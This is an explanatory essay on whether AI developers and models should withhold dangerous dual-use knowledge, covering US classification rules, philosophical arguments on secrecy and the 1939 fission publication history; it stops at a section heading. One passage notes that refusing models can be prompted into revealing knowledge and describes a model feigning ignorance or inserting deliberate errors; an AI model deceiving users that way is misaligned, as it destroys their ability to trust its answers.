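# Should AI Developers and AI Systems Withhold Knowledge for Society's Benefit?

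## What withholding knowledge means and how state secrecy works

Some knowledge, which specialists call dual-use, can both help and harm many people. A method for altering a virus may lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and a technique for finding software flaws can help engineers fix them or thieves exploit them. Such knowledge raises the question of who may withhold it, from whom, and for how long. Physicists faced that question in 1939, soon after the discovery that uranium atoms could split, and governments later built large systems of official secrecy to address it. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face it now because their models can discover dual-use knowledge and either explain it to anyone who asks or decline to.

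Withholding means knowingly keeping a finding, method, model or answer from people who would otherwise get it, without lying about it. The public-spirited reason to withhold is to avoid an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information.

### Five forms of withholding

People can hold knowledge back at five points on its way from an idea to a user.

1. They can leave the research undone, as when an AI developer decides never to train a model to design toxins.
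2. They can do the research and publish nothing, as when a laboratory finds a training method that makes models much better at hacking and tells nobody outside.
3. They can publish in part, as when a company announces that its model broke into a widely used program but leaves out the steps.
4. They can restrict access, as when a company offers its best flaw-finding model only to hospitals, banks and software makers that it has vetted.
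5. They can build a model that will not tell or does not know, as when a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, or has nothing to explain because its developer removed the relevant papers before training.

These choices differ in who loses the benefit. Research that nobody does leaves defenders as ignorant as attackers. Restricted access, called managed access when it comes with vetting and conditions, spares the chosen users that loss, but somebody has to choose them. When a model refuses to answer, the missing fact may still be in any university library, so the developer is mostly withholding patient teaching. A refusing model also still contains the knowledge, and a user with a clever enough prompt or a thief with a copy of the model may be able to extract it. A model that never learned the knowledge can't reveal it, but it also can't provide it to biologists with legitimate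 uses.

### Lying and trade secrecy

A person who answers "I will not discuss that" is withholding knowledge, while one who answers "there is nothing to discuss", when there is, is lying. The difference matters in practice because other people can contest an open refusal. The hardest case is a record whose existence is itself classified. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the main rulebook for US official secrets, lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that such a record exists. That response tells the questioner almost nothing, but it is not false. The same distinction applies to AI systems. A model that declines a question is withholding, but one that feigns ignorance or supplies a recipe with a deliberate error is deceiving its user, who can no longer tell which of its other answers to trust.

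Firms protect trade secrets with much the same measures used to withhold knowledge for the public's benefit, such as locked rooms and nondisclosure agreements, but they do it to stop rivals from copying their products. A firm would have little reason to keep a recipe from its rivals if they all had it already, whereas a dangerous method stays dangerous however many rivals have it. One rough test of a company's motive is therefore whether it would still withhold the information if it had no competitors.

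AI companies often have both a safety motive and a commercial motive for keeping the same information secret, because a technique that makes a model better at hacking probably makes it better at programming too. Outsiders can seldom tell which motive led to the decision. By contrast, the White House order on classification forbids officials to classify anything in order to restrain competition, to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare a person or agency embarrassment.

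### How to do it, that it can be done, that someone knows

Three things about a discovery can stay secret. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to break a common cipher. The method is capability knowledge, because anyone who has it can do the harm. The fact that the cipher can be broken reveals much less, and the fact that the laboratory has an unpublished result about ciphers reveals even less.

Announcing that something can be done while keeping the method secret is often the natural compromise. A bank can replace a weak cipher without knowing how the attack works, but only if someone tells the bank that the cipher is weak. However, the announcement also helps the attacker. A researcher who knows that a problem has a solution will spend longer on it and abandon fewer approaches, which makes independent rediscovery (someone else finding the same secret without a leak) more likely. How much more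 likely depends on the problem, and the people who hold the secret usually have to guess.

The existence of a result matters less to attackers than to the people whose job is to hold the secret-keeper to account. A legislator or journalist who knows that a company has an unpublished finding can at least ask about it. All three layers mattered when AI models found weaknesses in encryption in 2026.

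Harmless pieces of information can also become harmful when combined. US officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the individual items do not, and that connection meets the ordinary standards for secrecy. Officials wrote this rule with documents in mind, but a language model trained on most of the public literature can assemble such a compilation on request. A developer who checks only whether each fact is public may therefore miss the danger.

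### How the United States classifies information

A government classifies information by legally marking it so that only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it. In the United States, almost all the rules come from the President's executive orders, not from Congress. The Knight First Amendment Institute's September 2026 essay *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* names nuclear weapons information as the most notable exception, because a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, governs it. Under the "born secret" rule, this information is restricted from the moment anyone conceives of it.

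Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed on 29 December 2009, still governs everything else in 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) named it as the order in force and recorded that reviews led by the National Security Council through 2024 had produced no new policy. The order was still in use in September 2026, when its appeals panel was reviewing records about the attacks of 11 September 2001.

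The process starts with original classification, the first decision that information needs protection. Only the President, the Vice President, and officials with written authority may make it. In fiscal year 2024, 19 agencies reported 1,661 delegations of that authority. The official must find that the government owns, produced, or controls the information, or that someone produced it for the government. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, including weapons systems, cryptology, infrastructure vulnerabilities, and weapons of mass destruction. And the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that a leak could reasonably cause.

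The classification level depends on how much damage release could cause. Information is Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Officials must choose the lower level when they have significant doubt about which applies, and must not classify information at all when they have significant doubt that it needs to be secret. "Damage to the national security" means harm to national defense or foreign relations, which is narrower than harm to the public. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls the phrase vague and the decisions subjective, and describes the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) overruling the State Department's approval of documents for release.

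Most secrets come from derivative classification, in which people apply decisions that those 1,661 authorities have already made. An analyst who quotes a Secret report in a new memo, for example, must carry the marking over and needs no special authority to do so. Analysts can also work from a classification guide, in which an authorized official lists what to protect in a given subject, at which level and for how long. The last government-wide count, for 2017, was 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. A careless entry in a guide can therefore be repeated in many documents.

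A person normally needs three things to see classified information: a finding of eligibility from an agency (commonly called a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need for the specific information to carry out a lawful government task. Because of the last requirement, known as need to know, a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file. A few senior officials can set up special access programs with tighter rules for exceptionally threatened information. When lives are in imminent danger, an agency head may disclose classified information to people without clearance, but the information stays classified.

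Every original classification decision also needs a date or event that will end the secrecy. If the official cannot name an earlier one, the default is ten years, or up to 25 where the sensitivity requires it. Records of permanent historical value then lose their classification automatically on 31 December of the 25th year, whether or not anyone has reviewed them, so a record from September 2001 is due for declassification at the end of 2026. Agencies can claim exemptions on nine grounds, including that release would help weapons programs or harm US code systems. Most exempt records are due for declassification at 50 years. The identities of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for 75 years, and longer if the appeals panel agrees. A leak does not automatically end classification, so information can remain officially secret after it becomes public.

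One provision of the order comes close to addressing who should know dangerous information. In exceptional cases, an agency head may release information that still meets every test for secrecy if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the likely damage. The decision is discretionary, and the order gives nobody a right to court review.

### Who checks the classifiers

The Information Security Oversight Office, a small body within the National Archives, inspects agencies, issues them binding directives, and reports to the President each year. Its director can require an agency to declassify information that the agency classified in violation of the order. In fiscal year 2024, the office inspected five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of the 161 classified documents it examined. It also reviewed nine classification guides and found deficiencies in eight. The most common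 fault in the documents was a missing list of sources, a paperwork error that doesn't show how much of the information needed to be secret.

Under the order, people who hold classified information and think it is wrongly marked are "encouraged and expected" to challenge the marking, and they are protected from retribution. Members of the public can ask an agency to review a specific document. Both groups can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its six regular members are senior officials who represent the National Archives, the Justice, State and Defense Departments, the intelligence director's office and the National Security Advisor. An agency head who loses before the panel can appeal to the President, and the information stays classified during the appeal.

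Declassification can be slow, as the files of the 9/11 Commission show. The commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, wanted its records released as fully as possible. Congress created the Public Interest Declassification Board in 2000, and congressional leaders appoint four of its nine members, but the board can only advise. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) gave priority to two sets of the commission's records: a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence that reached presidents before the attacks, and seventeen interview transcripts. The interview with President Bush and Vice President Cheney was released in November 2022. The board's *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026) reports that interviews with Condoleezza Rice, CIA director George Tenet and others were still awaiting release almost 25 years after the attacks.

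The President, on the other hand, can declassify information quickly. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* that in mid-2026 President Trump said Pulte, one of his appointees, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. A former official warned that careless releases could expose cyber exploits and get people killed. There are checks below the President, but he has final authority over all of them.

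### A company's secrecy beside the state's

An AI company can copy the protective half of this system fairly easily. It can sort its files into tiers of sensitivity, run background checks on staff who handle the most sensitive ones, and open each project only to the people who work on it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs defense, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. Their help may include personnel vetting, threat intelligence and stronger protection for data centers. All these measures keep information in, and the memorandum contains no rule on when a company should release a finding.

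AI companies mostly lack the procedures governments use for releasing secrets. Like companies, government agencies mostly lack a secrecy statute outside nuclear matters, but they have a published rule that binds whoever classifies a document, and a marking on each document that identifies who classified it, why, and until when. A company's unpublished safety finding needs no such label and has no date on which it becomes public by default. An employee who thinks it should be published can argue with a manager or resign, but has no equivalent of the appeals panel, and an outsider who has never heard of the finding cannot ask for it.

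A company also has no oversight office with a standing right to inspect what it withholds. Outsiders do examine AI companies, but largely on terms the companies have accepted. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements did not cover every leading developer or provide for public transparency about the testing.

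Company secrecy is weaker than state secrecy in some ways, so it is not simply the more dangerous of the two. A company can dismiss or sue a leaker, while a government can also prosecute one. A company's rules bind only its own staff and partners, so a rival that finds the same result can publish it immediately. Rediscovery therefore limits how long a company can keep a secret, but its timing is unpredictable, and it may come before anyone has protected the people at risk.

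The two systems also leave a gap. Order 13526 covers only information that the government owns, controls, or had produced for it. A contractor who finds something that seems to need classifying must protect it and pass it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A company that makes the same discovery with its own money and model has no such duty under the order. Unless the discovery concerns nuclear weapons, the company is the first to decide whether to withhold it.

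The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, connects the two systems by directing agencies to build a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyberattack. The director of the National Security Agency is to decide which models cross the threshold. Developers may voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose some of those partners. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing. A developer could therefore learn from a classified assessment that its model is dangerous, and its cleared staff would have to keep the assessment secret, but the order would still leave the company free to release the model.

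## The moral arguments for and against keeping knowledge back

Long before AI companies existed, philosophers argued about when someone with a dangerous discovery may keep it secret. Most accept that secrecy can prevent harm. They disagree mainly about how far to trust the people who decide, and about what those people owe to everyone they don't tell.

### Harm from true information

The simplest argument for withholding knowledge rests on three premises: true information sometimes lets people do serious harm, the harm sometimes outweighs the good the information would do, and withholding the information would prevent the harm.

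The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked mostly on the first premise, and his *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues the ways true information can hurt people. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop alone, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing to information that is already public. Attackers must search countless ways to do harm for a good one, and a government that constantly talks about its weakness against viruses helps them search.

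The last category weakens a common defence of publishing, that the facts are already public. It also counts against clumsy secrecy, because a visible attempt to hide something signals that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

The catalogue leaves the other two premises open, and Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious these harms are. He thought the best response is often to ignore the hazard, since people may already invest too little in finding and spreading information, and ignorance has its own dangers. When partial knowledge causes the harm, the remedy may be to publish more. He also warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quoted Arthur Kantrowitz's remark that people inside a culture of secrecy gain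 status from access to deeper secrets. Someone who invokes an information hazard therefore still has to show that the risk exceeds the benefit and that silence would reduce it.

Bostrom also suggested that the best reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness may itself be an information hazard: norms of truthful reporting are fragile, and they may not survive if people keep making convenient exceptions for themselves.

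### An invention that nobody can take back

Weighing harms against benefits in the usual way may seem too permissive if a single discovery could be catastrophic. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

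Bostrom asked what would have happened if, in 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard would have wanted his colleagues to stop publishing, but few would have listened unless he gave the reason, and giving it would have spread the secret. If a government had banned nuclear physics, the expelled students would have tried to guess why, and some would have guessed right and told their friends.

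Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody has good reason to be confident that it is false.

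Bostrom called censorship "at best a stopgap measure", since other people can rediscover whatever one person hides. Secrecy can still delay a dangerous technology, and he argued that protective technologies should arrive before the destructive ones they guard against, or as soon after as possible. For lasting protection he looked to much stronger policing and global governance, including, for some black balls, real-time surveillance of everyone. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that black balls may exist but rejects worldwide state surveillance as unhelpful. One can reject such surveillance and still accept the narrower point about delay. The value of a secret then depends on what defenders do while it lasts, so a laboratory that hides a flaw for two years without helping anyone to fix it has achieved very little.

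### Acts that are right only if nobody knows

The arguments so far have been about hiding dangerous facts. A bolder argument would justify people in hiding their own conduct, including that they are withholding anything.

One argument for keeping knowledge back comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, who judged acts by how much happiness they produce. If consequences decide whether an act is right, and publicity changes the consequences, then the same act can be right in secret and wrong in the open. Sidgwick accepted this in *The Methods of Ethics* and also concluded that the doctrine itself should stay fairly secret, because most people would apply it badly.

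Sidgwick distinguished two sorts of exception to moral rules. The first sort is one that everyone could know about and adopt. For example, if all voters felt free to lie about how they voted in a secret ballot, this would only strengthen the ballot's secrecy. The second sort does good only while it remains rare, so the person who makes it has to hope that others will not copy it. Sidgwick could not show that such reasoning is always unsound, but he thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure enough of the facts to rely on it. A published policy of withholding instructions for making pathogens is an exception of the first sort. A company that secretly breaks its own publication policy, because it trusts its own judgement and nobody else's, relies on the second.

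De Lazari-Radek and Singer defended Sidgwick with examples in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010; Polish version, *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, 2013). In one, a soldier who has deserted faces a mandatory life sentence and begs a general for mercy because he has two small children. Only one or two trusted people know. The general quietly posts him away from the front and has the records destroyed. The army would fight worse if it learned that fathers could desert without punishment, but the secret is kept and the children don't lose their father. In a much harsher case, a surgeon could let a patient die during a delicate operation and use the organs to save four others. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accepted that killing the patient would be right if secrecy were perfect. They added that nobody can be sure of that in the real world, and that doctors should be told, in public and in private,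 that they must never consider it.

Bernard Williams gave this way of thinking its nickname, "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Williams (2009), *The point of view of the universe*, first published in 1982, connected Sidgwick's secret morality to a split between the impartial theory that justifies conduct and the dispositions people actually live by. The nickname also points to a practical objection, which de Lazari-Radek and Singer spelled out themselves. Colonial administrators could debate policy with one another and with the imperial government, but not with the people they were manipulating, so they would tend to persuade themselves that whatever suited the empire was best for everyone.

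De Lazari-Radek and Singer replied that this is a reason to distrust secret policies but doesn't prove that every one is wrong. They also listed reasons why people who judge by consequences should usually prefer openness: a shared code builds trust, open discussion catches errors, elites readily justify their own privileges, moral education has to happen in public, and most people strongly dislike being deceived. This concedes most of the practical argument to Williams. The only exceptions left are a few imagined cases with perfect secrecy, which no company or government can count on.

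Someone who argues in print that a moral theorist may properly conceal what morality requires also gives listeners a reason to discount whatever that person says next. The economist Bryan Caplan debated Singer and noticed that Singer, who had once argued that people must give away all their surplus, now asked them to give about 10% of their income to charity. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, Caplan concluded from this change that Singer was feigning moderation for the greater good. Caplan may be wrong about that, but Singer's published defense of concealment gave him a reason to be suspicious. An AI developer that reserved the right to mislead the public for its own good would meet the same suspicion, even when it told the truth.

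### Kant's publicity test

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for bad secrets that doesn't require knowing their contents. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he held that actions affecting other people's rights are unjust if their maxim, the policy behind them, "is not consistent with publicity". If announcing a policy would defeat it, that is probably because the people it affects would resist it and would be right to do so.

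The test applies to the policy rather than to each piece of information, so a company can pass it and still keep secrets. A company can announce that it will not publish working attacks on encryption until users have had time to switch, and the policy will still work. A policy of having its chatbot pretend not to know certain things would fail once announced, because users would stop believing the chatbot. So would a policy of citing safety whenever the company wants to hide something from a competitor. The test therefore supports the distinction between withholding and lying, and it rules out some commercial secrecy presented as caution.

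The publicity test has two weaknesses. Kant himself saw that an unjust policy can pass it, since a ruler with overwhelming power can announce such a policy and carry it out anyway. Anyone can also pass the test by describing a policy vaguely. "We withhold what is dangerous" is safe to announce because it doesn't tell the public what is being withheld.

Followers of Sidgwick reject the test outright, since the general who spares the deserter fails it. Brad Hooker, who thinks that right action means following the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, defends a version of it. His *Publicity in morality* (2010) replies to de Lazari-Radek and Singer on whether moral rules must be fit for everyone to know, teach and use in justifying themselves to others. They had objected that defining morality as public assumes an answer to a question that needs an argument. They had also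 found a gap in Hooker's theory, which lets people break ordinary rules to prevent disaster. Sometimes preventing one disaster requires an act that would cause another if it became known, and then Hooker's own rule seems to recommend concealing the act.

That gap matters because people who withhold dangerous knowledge nearly always say they are preventing a disaster. An exception for disasters is hard to refuse, but if the people who invoke it also decide in private what counts as a disaster, the publicity requirement no longer restrains them.

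### Mill, Merton and Bok on what silence does to knowledge

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known argument against suppression. Mill argued that a suppressed opinion may be true. The people who suppress it are sure it is false, but they are fallible, and when they decide the matter for everyone else, they treat their own certainty as absolute. He thought even a false opinion does some good, because people who never have to answer it forget why they believe the truth.

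Mill's argument that a suppressed opinion may be true applies better to the judgement that knowledge is dangerous than to the knowledge itself. Nobody hides the recipe for a nerve agent because they think it is false. Mill also allowed limits where words lead directly to harm. He thought a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but a speaker who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house may deserve punishment. The judgement that knowledge is dangerous, however, is an opinion that could be wrong, and the people best placed to correct it are often outsiders who cannot see the evidence. A laboratory that overestimates a danger and withholds the finding may never learn of its mistake, whereas one that publishes too much may soon find out from the harm that results.

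Robert Merton, a sociologist, argued in 1942 that scientists share a norm under which discoveries belong to the whole community, and that secrecy is the opposite of this norm. The discoverer earns little beyond recognition, because every finding builds on earlier work that others gave away. AI developers seem to owe an especially large debt to other researchers, because their models learn from an enormous body of published research. But that debt does not settle what researchers owe to a bystander who might die in an attack. Scientists who withhold one method can still follow most of the norm by publishing the rest of their results and letting qualified colleagues check the method, although this excludes some of the community.

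In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok defined secrecy as intentional concealment and held that, unlike lying, it should not be presumed wrong. People need some control over what others know about them, if only to keep a diary or plan a surprise. She was stricter about secrecy combined with power, because it lets people in control escape criticism that might correct them, and their judgement gets worse. In such cases, she held, they must justify their secrecy. On this account, a lone researcher who quietly drops a worrying project needs much less justification than a company or agency that withholds findings affecting millions of people.

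### Consent to what citizens cannot see

Some policies fail if they are public. Surprise food inspections, for example, do not work if the inspector publishes the dates. Yet in a democracy, citizens are supposed to authorize what officials do in their name, and they cannot consent to actions they do not know about. Thompson (1999) argues in *Democratic Secrecy* that a government may keep a secret only if the decision to keep it is itself open to public judgement. Voters can debate whether inspectors should arrive unannounced, and vote out the officials who allow it, without learning the dates.

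The answer works well when people can discuss a category of secrets without revealing any of the secrets in it. Advocates of openness often reason in terms of such categories. For instance, *On Liberty, the Right to Know, and Public Discourse* (Stiglitz, 1999) discusses privacy, confidentiality and national security as possible exceptions to the public's right to know.

Asking the public to approve a category of secrets works less well when the category has only one member. If a company asks whether it should hide an attack on one widely used cipher, it reveals that the attack exists, which is already an idea hazard. The company could ask more broadly about serious flaws in common software, but then the public would be judging something much vaguer than the actual decision. Citizens can also approve a sensible rule without knowing whether officials follow it. They need someone who is allowed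 to see the secret and does not answer to its keeper, such as a judge, an inspector or an appeals panel. A fixed release date also helps, although if it is twenty-five years away, the officials responsible will have retired by the time voters can judge them.

Publicity also has drawbacks. *Nobody wants to be perfectly transparent*, the Independent Institute's review of Brian Kogelmann's book *Secret Government*, describes the book's argument that open legislatures and open deliberation harm democracy in some ways while helping it in others. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* revisits Thompson's defence using what philosophers call the content-independence of political authority, meaning that a legitimate law binds people because of who made it, whatever it requires. If that is right, citizens might be bound by some decisions whose details they have not seen. But a private company lacks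 this authority because nobody elected it, so its secrets need some other justification. The nearest substitute is a published rule with an independent check.

### Protecting other people and protecting the hearer

People may withhold knowledge to protect others from what the recipient could do with it, or to protect the recipient. Philosophers call the second practice epistemic paternalism, especially when the aim is to keep the recipient from forming bad beliefs. The two need different justifications. A stranger's willingness to accept the risk is no reason to explain how to poison a reservoir, because the risk falls on others. But if an adult is willing to hear her own diagnosis, that is an almost decisive reason to tell her.

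Bostrom listed cases in which most people already accept ignorance. Some protect third parties, as military secrets do, and others benefit the person kept ignorant. Film reviewers leave out the ending for the viewer's sake, and the viewer would usually thank them for it. Courts serve both purposes when they keep prejudicial information from jurors, who know that such rules exist. This is a standard example of epistemic paternalism because it is partly meant to improve the jurors' own reasoning, but the defendant has the most at stake.

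Paternalism easily leads to deception. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cited a Catholic textbook of medical ethics which advised that if a feverish patient asked for his temperature and the truth might alarm him, the nurse could say it was normal today and silently add that it was normal for someone in his condition. That answer leaves him with a false belief, whereas if the nurse had openly refused to tell him, he could have insisted on knowing.

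One test of a reason for withholding knowledge is whether the hearer's informed consent would remove it. Consent would usually remove the reason for withholding a frightening but accurate prognosis, but not a pathogen recipe, which endangers other people. A question about lethal drug doses from someone who may be in crisis falls in between, because the hearer is the one at risk but may not be in a state to consent. Developers' written rules for what their models may say aim to protect both other people and the user. A rule that protects other people can justify a firm refusal to everyone, but a rule for the user's own good seldom can.

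### Why several careful people leak more than one

All of these arguments treat the decision as one person's, but often several groups have the same finding and any of them can release it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagined scientists who accidentally create an airborne strain of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most of them think publishing the work is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone has the details.

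The problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions. The bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins, and *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the observation that this bidder may well have paid too much, given what everybody else thought. Similarly, even when nobody is selfish or reckless, the person who releases a finding tends to be the one who most underestimates its danger.

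Suppose that five laboratories hold a finding that is too dangerous to release, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. If they judge independently, the chance that all five withhold it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 41%. That chance rises to 65% with ten laboratories and 88% with twenty. To bring the risk for five laboratories down to 10%, each would have to cut its own error rate to about 2%.

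The decision rule matters as much as how careful the laboratories are. In the table, each laboratory also has an assumed 10% chance of making the opposite mistake, judging a safe finding dangerous.

| Who can release the finding | Chance that a dangerous finding gets out | Chance that a safe finding stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
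| Only all five together | 0.001% | 41% |

Giving everyone a veto therefore reverses the unilateralist's curse, because one person's misjudgment can then keep useful knowledge secret. Bostrom and colleagues illustrated this with the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Under these assumptions, a majority vote makes both wrongful release and needless secrecy rare. Whether it is the best rule depends on the stakes. If a wrongful release could kill millions and a wrongful delay would set research back by a year, even a fairly high rate of needless secrecy may be worth accepting.

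The model's assumptions will not hold exactly for real laboratories. Voting helps only to the extent that the laboratories make different errors. If all five rely on the same faulty risk assessment, the chance of a wrongful release will stay near 10% under any of the three rules. The model also assumes that everyone wants the common good and that errors in either direction are equally likely. But a company that expects to profit from release may lean towards calling a finding safe, while one that would lose business may lean towards calling it dangerous.

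Bostrom and colleagues proposed that people in this position should hold back from acting alone, and described several ways to do so. They can pool their evidence and reasoning, although if the information is dangerous, pooling it may be the disclosure they are trying to avoid. They can correct their own estimates, as a shrewd bidder bids below what an item seems to be worth. A laboratory that is alone in thinking something is safe would treat that as evidence that it may be wrong. In one version of the model, a lone decision-maker should act on any positive estimate of the benefit, but with four potential actors, each should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. They can also defer to a law, an institution or a vote while privately disagreeing, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A laboratory that cannot contact the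 others can try to imagine how they would vote.

Voting on whether to release a finding still requires someone to decide who votes. Limiting the vote to everyone able to release the finding is the natural choice, but it excludes the millions of people whom the release might hurt. It also excludes people who never learned to do the research because they thought it unwise, which biases the vote towards enthusiasts. That bias could be large among AI companies, since a company that declined to train a model to find software flaws would have no findings to release and therefore no vote.

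The most serious objection comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought he should not, so a vote among those colleagues would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have done more good than harm in the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, emphasizes this concession. But Bostrom and colleagues also argued that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that a wider electorate, including the public the papers concerned, might have sided with Ellsberg.

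They also pointed out that the curse is only one of several pressures. Where people already defer too much to authority, a bias towards acting alone can bring the overall amount of independent action closer to the right level. An employee who has signed a nondisclosure agreement and fears dismissal already has strong reasons to keep quiet. The case for further restraint is therefore weaker there than among five independent laboratories that can each publish immediately and get the credit.

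## Fission research and the hydrogen bomb article, 1939 to 1979

In the spring of 1939, Otto Hahn, Fritz Strassmann, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had just discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium atom by a neutron. If each fission released two or more new neutrons, those could split more atoms, and the resulting chain reaction might be used to generate power for a city or to build a bomb that could destroy one. Several laboratories were close to finding that fission did release enough neutrons, and any one of them could publish it. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist in Bostrom's thought experiment about an easy nuclear bomb, tried to keep that result out of print.

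### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

*Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 account by the historian Spencer Weart, draws on letters and interviews. Szilard thought of a chain reaction in 1933, patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists suspected that he wanted the patent for money. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

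After the discovery of fission, Szilard took his worry to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on fission, to say that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. Fermi disliked withholding it, but after a long argument with Szilard and Edward Teller he accepted the majority's wish and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the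 Columbia papers.

No one had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. At the end of March, Szilard and Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan to keep the number secret. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that secrecy could work.

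Joliot's group turned the plan down. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and the group expected somebody else to publish if they did not, in which case they could lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. As far as they knew, only two refugees were behind the plan. They also doubted that manuscripts passed around four countries could be kept from Germany and the Soviet Union. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the same discovery as Joliot's group. Joliot's final cable read "QUESTION STUDIED MY OPINION IS TO PUBLISH NOW".

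*Nature* printed the French estimate, between three and four neutrons per fission, on 22 April 1939. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Within weeks German scientists had written to two ministries about uranium. George Thomson also warned the British government, so the paper alerted both Germany and its opponents.

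The unilateralist's curse explains only part of this failure. Joliot thought a bomb was many years away, and his laboratory's judgement was enough to overrule the rest. But he also refused because he did not trust the others to keep the agreement. Weart thought that a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have made the plan more plausible to the French.

### American journals go quiet

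After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. American scientists mostly kept publishing. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to impose secrecy. The only answer he got came in April 1940, when an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own long paper on how a nuclear reactor might work. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his doctoral thesis, and Louis Turner at Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element capable of fission, later called plutonium. But on 15 June the journal printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley reporting the first step towards producing that element. They had not seen the connection with fission.

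Protests from scientists as far away as Britain helped settle the argument over secrecy. Around the beginning of June, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already found a way to organize secrecy. He asked journal editors to send every paper touching on fission to his committee, whose members reviewed the papers by post and either cleared or withheld them. Scientists whose papers were withheld could expect eventual publication with the original date and an acknowledgment of their public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled what Americans published on fission, with no government participation. The arrangement was still voluntary when Glenn Seaborg's group in California discovered plutonium. Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that the group submitted its letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed unpublished until after the war.

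Breit had advantages that Szilard lacked in 1939. Few colleagues needed persuading because France was collapsing, and he had to win over only a handful of editors. The promise of a dated publication also addressed one of Joliot's objections, that scientists who stayed silent would lose credit to a rival.

### The graphite measurement

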